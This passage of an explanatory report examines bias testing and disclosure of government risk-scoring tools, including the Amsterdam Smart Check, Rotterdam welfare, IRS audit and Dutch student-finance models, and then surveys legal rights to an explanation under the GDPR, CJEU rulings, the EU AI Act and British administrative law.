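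Language had a larger effect. When the researchers changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. When they combined traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people would be very unusual in real life, so the fivefold figure is less reliable than the results for single traits.

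All these results are flag rates. The city withheld the labels recording who had committed fraud, again citing privacy, so outsiders could not calculate a false positive rate for any group. The model could in principle have flagged more people with poor Dutch because they broke more rules, but there are good reasons to doubt that it had learned this reliably. People under 27 were nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients but only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data, even though age was the most important factor in the score.

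The model was also not very good at finding fraud. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection, and random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam had written a test for over-represented groups into its code, but the city confirmed that it never used the test. It suspended the model in 2021. Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished the investigation, reports that outside auditors had by then found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city says its own assessments also found bias, which it couldn't remove even after changing the variables four times. It accepted the journalists' findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for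 migrant background.

France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its model before deciding whether to keep it.

### American tax audits: inferring who belongs to which group

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, and its audit selection software doesn't use race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analyzed 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, and found that the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

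The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, and a combination of name and neighbourhood is five times as common among Black taxpayers as among others. For a taxpayer with that combination, the odds of being Black rise from 12:88 to 60:88, a probability of about 41%. This is far too uncertain to label one person, but the probabilities are informative over millions of returns.

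The researchers then calculated the gap in two ways. One weights each taxpayer's audit result by the probability that the taxpayer is Black. This tends to understate the gap, because it misses any racial difference between people with similar names and neighbourhoods. The other measures how steeply the audit rate rises with that probability. This tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods can also be associated with poverty, which raises the chance of an audit regardless of race. The true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Both exceed the IRS's overall audit rate of about 0.5%.

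To check this reasoning, the team matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had reported their own race. The two methods erred in the expected directions. The result also held in other tax years and with other ways of estimating race.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. They faced more audits even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so underreporting does not fully explain the difference.

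The team tested another explanation using audits of nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers. Because the usual software hadn't chosen these people, the researchers could use the results to estimate what different selection rules would have found. A simulated rule that targets overclaimed credits, as the main IRS program does, selected Black claimants more often than others, while one that targets the largest total underreporting selected them less often. The biggest underreporters in this group tend to be people who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black.

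The disparity therefore came largely from what the IRS had decided to look for. Heavier auditing of the credit goes back to a 1997 political deal that protected its funding. Changing the target would uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more, since checking business accounts takes longer than asking by post for proof that a child lives at home.

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. TIGTA reports that the division responsible started 53% fewer audits of the credit in the 2024 fiscal year, a drop from 183,607 to 86,521. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model, began testing two machine-learning models, and filled in many of the missing parental Social Security numbers. Halving the number of audits spares many Black families an unnecessary audit, but it need not change the ratio between the groups' audit rates. If the rates for two groups fall from 3% and 1% to 1.5%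 and 0.5%, the first group is still audited at three times the rate of the second.

By May 2025, the IRS had not set a measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and it wanted to wait until most audits closed before reporting on the new model. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's project page *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*, updated in May 2026, still describes the bias as a finding to follow up. The service plans a similar check on the help it gives taxpayers.

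### Dutch student grants: linked statistics

The Dutch student-finance agency's points score contained nothing about students' origin. The first sign of trouble came in 2023, when lawyers reported that 97% of their nearly 400 clients accused of fraud had a migration background, as van Schie and colleagues record. The figure was alarming but hard to interpret, because people who hire a lawyer aren't a random sample of those accused, and it excludes students whom the agency checked and cleared, or never checked.

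To compare groups properly, the auditors needed the origin of every student in the system, which the agency didn't hold. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, holds it for the whole population. It linked its records to the agency's and returned only totals for each group, so neither the agency nor the auditors saw any student's origin. The totals showed that students with a non-European migration background were more often given high scores, and more often checked, than students of Dutch origin. The factors in the score plausibly explain the difference, since vocational education and living close to one's parents are more common in some groups than in others.

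The agency stopped using the score in 2023. The education minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, and the government later agreed to repay students.

Linked statistics like these are probably the most convincing evidence an outsider can get about flag rates, because they cover everyone and don't rely on guesses based on names. They don't show who was honest, because the agency would have needed to check enough randomly chosen students in each group to find that out.

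### Britain: an internal analysis

The Department for Work and Pensions tested its advances model for bias itself, but the public learned the result only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain the internal fairness analysis in 2024. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, saying that fraudsters could use the information. It had not tested for race, sex or religion.

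The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because an official makes the final decision. That is a weak answer, because the finding is about who gets sent to the official. But the finding is also hard to use against the department. In a system that handles hundreds of thousands of requests, a statistically significant gap can be half a percentage point or 20 points. Without the size and direction of the gap, nobody outside can calculate any of the four measures. The argument about fraudsters is also unconvincing for most of these traits, since a claimant can't change their age to avoid a check.

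The department has since published a fairness assessment of the model, so the disclosure did have some effect.

### Testing for bias without holding sensitive data

In all these cases, someone has to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. An agency that doesn't collect this data can discriminate for a decade without finding out. But people may have good reason not to want a government to know their ethnicity. The Dutch tax authority kept a fraud database that included notes on a "non-western appearance" and on donations to mosques, according to van Schie and colleagues. Anyone in that database might reasonably object to another office collecting their ethnicity, even for a fairness test.

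Where population registers exist, it is a good solution to have a statistics office do the linking. In the United States, where the census publishes how common surnames are in each racial group, inferring race from names is more widely available, but the errors aren't random. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) is about this problem, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a different method and applies it to tax relief on mortgage interest. Inference also creates new sensitive data about people who never supplied it. Elzayn and colleagues limited this risk by having Treasury economists do every step that required names and pass on only anonymised results.

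The controlled test in Rotterdam can be run without knowing anyone's real ethnicity, but an auditor can change only the fields that a model contains. The Rotterdam model had no field for ethnicity, so the researchers had to test language instead and argue that it was a fair stand-in.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tried another approach on the Dutch student data. Their program clusters people with similar characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually bad results, without using data on origin. It found disparities that the national statistics had already revealed. Their simulations also exposed pitfalls, including that a search through enough clusters will find one that looks bad by chance. A person still has to work out who is in each flagged cluster and whether the law protects them.

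Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding a test's results than for withholding the records behind them. All four measures can be calculated from four counts for each group: people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly left alone. Rotterdam could have kept its fraud labels secret and still published the eight counts needed to compare women with men. Very small groups would need merging so that nobody could recognise an individual.

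The last two counts are harder to get because they depend on random checks like those the IRS runs. These checks bother a few honest claimants whom the tool would not have flagged.

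## What happened when Amsterdam tested and disclosed its welfare model?

Few governments have followed critics' recommendations for building a decision tool as closely as Amsterdam. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias, took outside advice, consulted a council that included welfare recipients, published a register entry and gave its code to journalists who asked for it. In live use the model performed no better than caseworkers and showed new signs of bias, and the city stopped the project in November 2023.

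Amsterdam's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to choose which applications to investigate instead, so that it could investigate fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

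### Fifteen factors and 3,400 old investigations

Smart Check was an additive model, the type whose curves anyone can print and read. Its 15 factors included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

*Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps after the tool flags an application: one employee checks whether the flag is deserved, another investigates, and a third decides on the application.

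The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned officials' prejudices.

### The first model's results

The city ran the model in May 2022 and found that it was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports later published results for this original version:

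| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The flag rate, the false positive rate and the wrongly flagged share were higher for non-Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong than a flagged non-Dutch one.

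The reason is a difference in base rates, which these figures reveal. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, and those people made up 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants whose files didn't need investigating. That second group must therefore be 17.68 ÷ 0.4388, or about 40% of non-Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of about 60%. The same sum for Dutch applicants gives a base rate of about 47%. Out of 1,000 people in each group:

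| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

The difference in base rates could account for almost the whole gap in false positive rates. If the model had been as precise for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, and had caught the same share of problem files, its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 43%. But this defends the model only if the base rates are right, and they come from officials' own judgements. They are also far higher than the city would see among ordinary applicants, so the table is a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly flag people in normal use.

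### Which gap to close

The city decided to equalise the wrongly flagged share because it reasoned that needless investigations do real harm and that every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

This fits the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which uses a series of questions to help developers choose a fairness measure. For a tool that can hurt people, it recommends looking at false positives, then choosing a measure based on whether the main concern is everyone in a group, the people flagged, or the innocent. An earlier question is whether developers trust their labels. If they don't, the handbook recommends a different method, which is to change a person's characteristics and see whether the result changes. Given what the city said about its labels, it had some reason to use that method.

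The city's chosen measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, also made the problem look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people whose files were fine, they were 70% more likely. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7% to match the Dutch share, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The choice of measure matters less when nearly everyone is innocent. If 7% of non-Dutch and 5% of Dutch applicants had problems in their files, and 5% of each group were wrongly flagged, the chances of a wrong flag for innocent applicants would be 5.4% and 5.3%. The city's choice was therefore more defensible for live use than for its test data.

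### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 500 people with a Western nationality, of whom 200 have the label "investigation-worthy", and 500 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 300 do. A developer can then reweight the cases as follows:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
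| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts anything. When the developer retrains the model, a factor that was useful mainly because it correlated with nationality, such as a particular housing history, loses most of its influence. These numbers are invented, but the city moved its weights in the same directions.

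The reweighting seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model can be fair to women and fair to migrants and still be unfair to migrant women. If four groups are the same size, and the model wrongly flags 20% of Dutch men, 10% of Dutch women, 10% of migrant men and 20% of migrant women, the average is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants. Yet migrant women are wrongly flagged twice as often as Dutch women. A developer can check for this combination, but there are always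 more combinations, and the groups soon become too small to measure.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly increased, but each was about as likely to find something as under the caseworkers' process.

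Investigations increased because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were problem files. It therefore greatly overestimated how common such cases were among ordinary applicants, and the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as well. One possible explanation is that reweighting removes a pattern from old data, and new applicants may not follow the old patterns closely enough for the correction to work.

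The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of the model. It says the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the counts behind its findings. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time.

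But the city had set itself a stricter test. It wanted to be able to say that the model did not discriminate, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say so. He wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot.

The model's weak performance also weakened its legal position. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) explains that under Dutch law, a neutral-looking practice may disadvantage a protected group only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Finding errors in welfare applications is a legitimate aim, but it is hard to call a model suitable or necessary when it finds them no better than the people it replaces.

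### The caseworkers were biased too

The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did badly in the live pilot. The original model had introduced a bias against migrants that the caseworkers' selections didn't show. Without this comparison, people might have assumed the model had copied that bias from the caseworkers.

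The comparison also raises doubts about the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to a process that has its own biases. The city had promised a report on those biases but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council that represented welfare recipients, was not surprised by the biases. She told reporters that her council had always said the existing process discriminated.

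There is still reason to be stricter with the model, because the city was choosing whether to add it to a working system and had justified it largely by its fairness. That is an argument against replacing the caseworkers with Smart Check, but it doesn't excuse leaving the caseworkers as they are. The city can count their wrong flags by sex and nationality every year, using the same kind of count it can do for a model.

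### What the recipients' council wanted

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, covering the model's factors, the bias analysis and the likely effects on caseworkers' jobs. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

Its members objected that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. They also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's data in this way when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and they worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

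The city took the council's advice to remove age and reduce the number of factors, but rejected its advice not to build the model. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. That may be true, but it is a strange complaint, because consulting people means allowing them to say no.

The proportionality objection can be challenged, because caseworkers were already checking every application. The objection about democratic control was stronger. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than consulting them. The councillors first decided on Smart Check in April 2024, when they agreed with the alderman that it should end.

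The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. But in early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end it, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

### Outsiders' tests on the city's own data

Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real records and returned only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse, calls this a first, as far as Lighthouse's staff know.

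The totals gave the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for eight characteristics, including sex, citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training data, the test before the pilot and the pilot, with the model before and after reweighting. Outsiders used these totals to discover the bias against parents, which the city confirmed it had not looked for.

The method has weaknesses. The journalists had to trust that officials ran the tests honestly, though they saw no sign of tampering. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the conclusions essentially the same. The totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the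 model treated migrant women.

An agency could fix some of this with little effort by saving the exact data split and model version whenever it runs a test. If an independent office ran the tests, people would have much less need to trust the agency.

Lighthouse Reports draws one conclusion that is too strong. It found that reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives and widened the gap in false discovery rates, and it concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But better records can shrink all the gaps at once, even when base rates differ. Suppose they had let the original model catch 300 problem files per 1,000 Dutch applicants instead of 209, and wrongly flag 150 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 instead of 177:

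| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | With better records |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it is much more likely to trade one gap for another.

### A failed tool or a successful test?

De Zwart thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but on a project it should never have tried. Weerts likewise argues that measurements and technical fixes are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because discrimination also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected quickly.

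A more favourable view is that the safeguards worked. The city defined success, found that the model fell short and ended the project after a few months of live use. Rotterdam, by contrast, never ran its own bias test. Openness probably helped in Amsterdam, since Groot Wassink told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him if the pilot had shown enormous bias. An official whose results stay secret faces much less risk of such criticism.

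Both views are largely right. Smart Check failed as a replacement for caseworkers, but testing and disclosure succeeded in revealing that failure. One city's experience can't show that every such model would fail, but Rotterdam has reached a similar position. According to its Algorithm Register entry, it explored an improved risk model and currently can't develop one that fits its policy. Amsterdam has not turned against algorithms in general. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) wrote in October that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and gave checking parking payments as an example of a good use.

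The city's public record of the project is less impressive than its testing. The register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but doesn't explain why the city stopped. It still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than the current process and judging applications better than a staff member, which is what the city believed before the pilot.

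Openness also did little to persuade the people who spoke for applicants. The Participation Council knew far more about Smart Check than an applicant would learn from a letter, and it still wanted the city to stop. It objected mainly to scoring applicants at all, and a clearer model wouldn't have addressed that. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It could have asked recipients and elected councillors whether to score applicants in 2019, before it spent most of that money.

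## What must an agency tell the person it decides about?

Amsterdam gave journalists the code of its welfare model because it chose to. A claimant who wants to know how a tool handled her own case needs a legal right, and depending on where she lives, the law may entitle her to some of the following:

| What the law may require | What Ana would learn |
|---|---|
| Notice | That software scored her application |
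| The logic involved | That the score used her moves, her income and the time since her last job, and how each affected it |
| Reasons | Which benefit rule she failed, and on what facts |
| The code | Every step of the calculation, if someone can read it for her |

Agencies had to give reasons for many kinds of refusal long before they used computers. Rights to be told that software was used and what logic it follows are newer, and most apply only when software decides alone. This seriously limits them, because benefit agencies often use software to choose whom to check and leave the decision to an official.

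### Notice that a tool was used

In the European Union, the main source of these rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies and most public bodies. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request the same information. But organisations owe this only for decisions covered by Article 22. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, software alone makes it, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit counts as a legal effect.

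Article 22 of the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A public body will usually rely on a law. The GDPR's minimum safeguards, which include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, apply only to decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own "suitable measures", so a benefit claimant's protection depends heavily on what her parliament put in it.

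France requires more of its public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so on the decision, even if an official made it with the algorithm's help. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. On request, the agency must also disclose the data it used and their source, how much the algorithm contributed, and the weights applied to that person's situation. In France, Ana could ask for her points and see that she got six for her three moves. However, agencies can withhold all this if disclosure would interfere with detecting or preventing offences, and a fraud office could easily argue that it would.

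Universities also have an exception for the algorithms they can use to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. A students' union challenged the exception because it wanted to see those algorithms. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld it, on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used an algorithm. Applicants can therefore learn the criteria only when it is too late to act on them that year.

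### What "the logic involved" means

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU settled most of the question in two cases about credit scores.

The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

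In the other case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not properly explained the assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough. CK went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed the formula, her value on each factor, and other people's scores to check hers against.

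The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) ruling confirmed that a person has a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must still explain the decision even if its model is complicated.

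The Court suggested that it might be enough to give someone a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Ana's agency could then meet the duty by truthfully telling her how a different income would have changed the result, without leading her to the mistake in her address records.

The word "actually" may matter for agencies that explain a complex model with a second, simpler one. The account CK received didn't match her result, and a claimant could face the same problem whenever the two models disagree. The Court didn't discuss such methods, but a claimant could reasonably argue that an approximation doesn't describe the principles the agency actually applied.

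### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, applied these principles to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked how SCHUFA calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had largely sided with them. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court reasoned that when a business in effect let the score decide whether to accept a customer, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each category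 of data and how much each rating counted. SCHUFA cannot justify a refusal just by calling its method a trade secret.

The cases return to the court in Dresden, which must examine each score, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. But they doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, presumably because no lender relies on it.

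Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, which also covers public bodies, lets people ask for the criteria and procedures behind a fully automated decision. If an organisation withholds them as trade secrets, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The person still gets no explanation, but an independent body can look for discrimination that she probably couldn't have found from an explanation of her own case.

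### From credit bureaus to public bodies

The European rulings interpret rules that also bind welfare agencies, so an agency that lets software refuse claims must explain the software's logic in the way the Court described. SCHUFA's argument fails for agencies too, because if a contractor calculates a score and officials nearly always follow it, producing the score may count as the decision. The German judgment doesn't bind the administrative courts that hear most cases against German agencies, but it applies the same article of the GDPR.

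Public bodies have legal defences against disclosure that credit bureaus usually lack. The GDPR lets legislatures restrict the right to information where this is necessary and proportionate, including to protect tax and social security systems. The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime, which falls under a separate directive with weaker access rights.

The biggest obstacle is that Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) uses fraud detection as its example of a tool that usually falls outside the article, because the algorithm only picks out suspects and officials then investigate them. Ana's agency works this way. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, it can say that the official refused her claim because of her bank statements, not her score of 0.31.

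European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". If an official approves every recommendation after a few seconds, the decision is still fully automated. The agency knows how long the official spent on a claimant's file and how often officials depart from the tool's recommendations, but the claimant doesn't. She would therefore need information from the agency to prove that she has a right to information. The German judges' criticism of excessive demands for proof should help her if other courts follow it.

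### SyRI: a tool that only selected people

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies, including records on work, taxes, benefits and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Officials decided what to do about the people it flagged, but nobody had a duty to tell those people that SyRI had flagged them. The government also kept the risk model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it.

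Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued over SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but neither they nor the people SyRI flagged could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They therefore found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The court left open whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, because it could decide the case without answering that question.

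The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended, even though officials had made every final decision. That was a far bigger result than an explanation for one claimant, but it didn't tell anyone whether SyRI had flagged them or why. The ruling also depended on how much data SyRI could combine, so a tool that uses only an agency's own records might well pass the same test.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

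The European Parliament added a right to the EU's AI Act that fits partly automated decisions better. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if an official made the decision, as long as it was "on the basis of" the system's output.

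In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the right to an explanation applies to any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They note that a recital, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, is worded more narrowly and refers to decisions based mainly on the output. Under the narrower wording, Ana has no right to an explanation, because her refusal was based on her bank statements. Under the wider reading, she could at least argue that she has one, since nobody would have asked for those statements without the score.

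The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It is less clear whether the list covers tools that only choose whom to check. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only apply rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded Australia's Robodebt and might also exclude the Dutch student-finance score.

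Suppliers can also classify a system on the list as not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. AlgoSoc warns that they may use this exemption to avoid explaining anything. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a supplier's valid exemption removes the right to an explanation, but that an agency can't avoid giving one by claiming to have used a high-risk system in a harmless way. A system that scores individual people's risk can't qualify for the exemption, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. Software that summarises case files would have a better chance of qualifying.

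It is hard to say when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed many of its high-risk rules shortly before that date. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections of the Act include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the Act's annex, and that the EU's stated reasons for the delay, which EUR-Lex gives as late technical standards and late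 national authorities, have little to do with explaining a refusal. The claimant's reading fits the text somewhat better, but until a court rules on the question, she can't count on getting an explanation.

The Act's duty to notify people that a high-risk system helps decide about them is postponed until December 2027. Until then, a claimant may have a right to an explanation of a system that the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her about.

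Some agencies will have even longer to comply. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique of the amendments by digital rights groups, notes that systems already on the market by December 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A welfare agency that installs a model in November 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires the agency to notify anyone.

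### Britain and the duty to inquire

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, people subject to a significant decision have a right to information about it, and they can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

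None of this applies where an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the common law can partly fill this gap through the duty to inquire, which requires an authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before deciding.

The duty comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which would have meant selecting pupils in very little time. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary decided the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock objected that the education secretary had never found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without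 the teachers' help.

Huq reasons that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation needs to know the facts of the case, whether the system suits the task, and how reliable it is. The more she relies on the system, the more the authority should have found out about it.

The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews would be a good test. The department knew from its pilot that some summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, yet it checked very few once the tool was in use. If a caseworker refused a claim after reading only the summary, the claimant could argue that the department had failed to find out whether it could safely rely on the tool.

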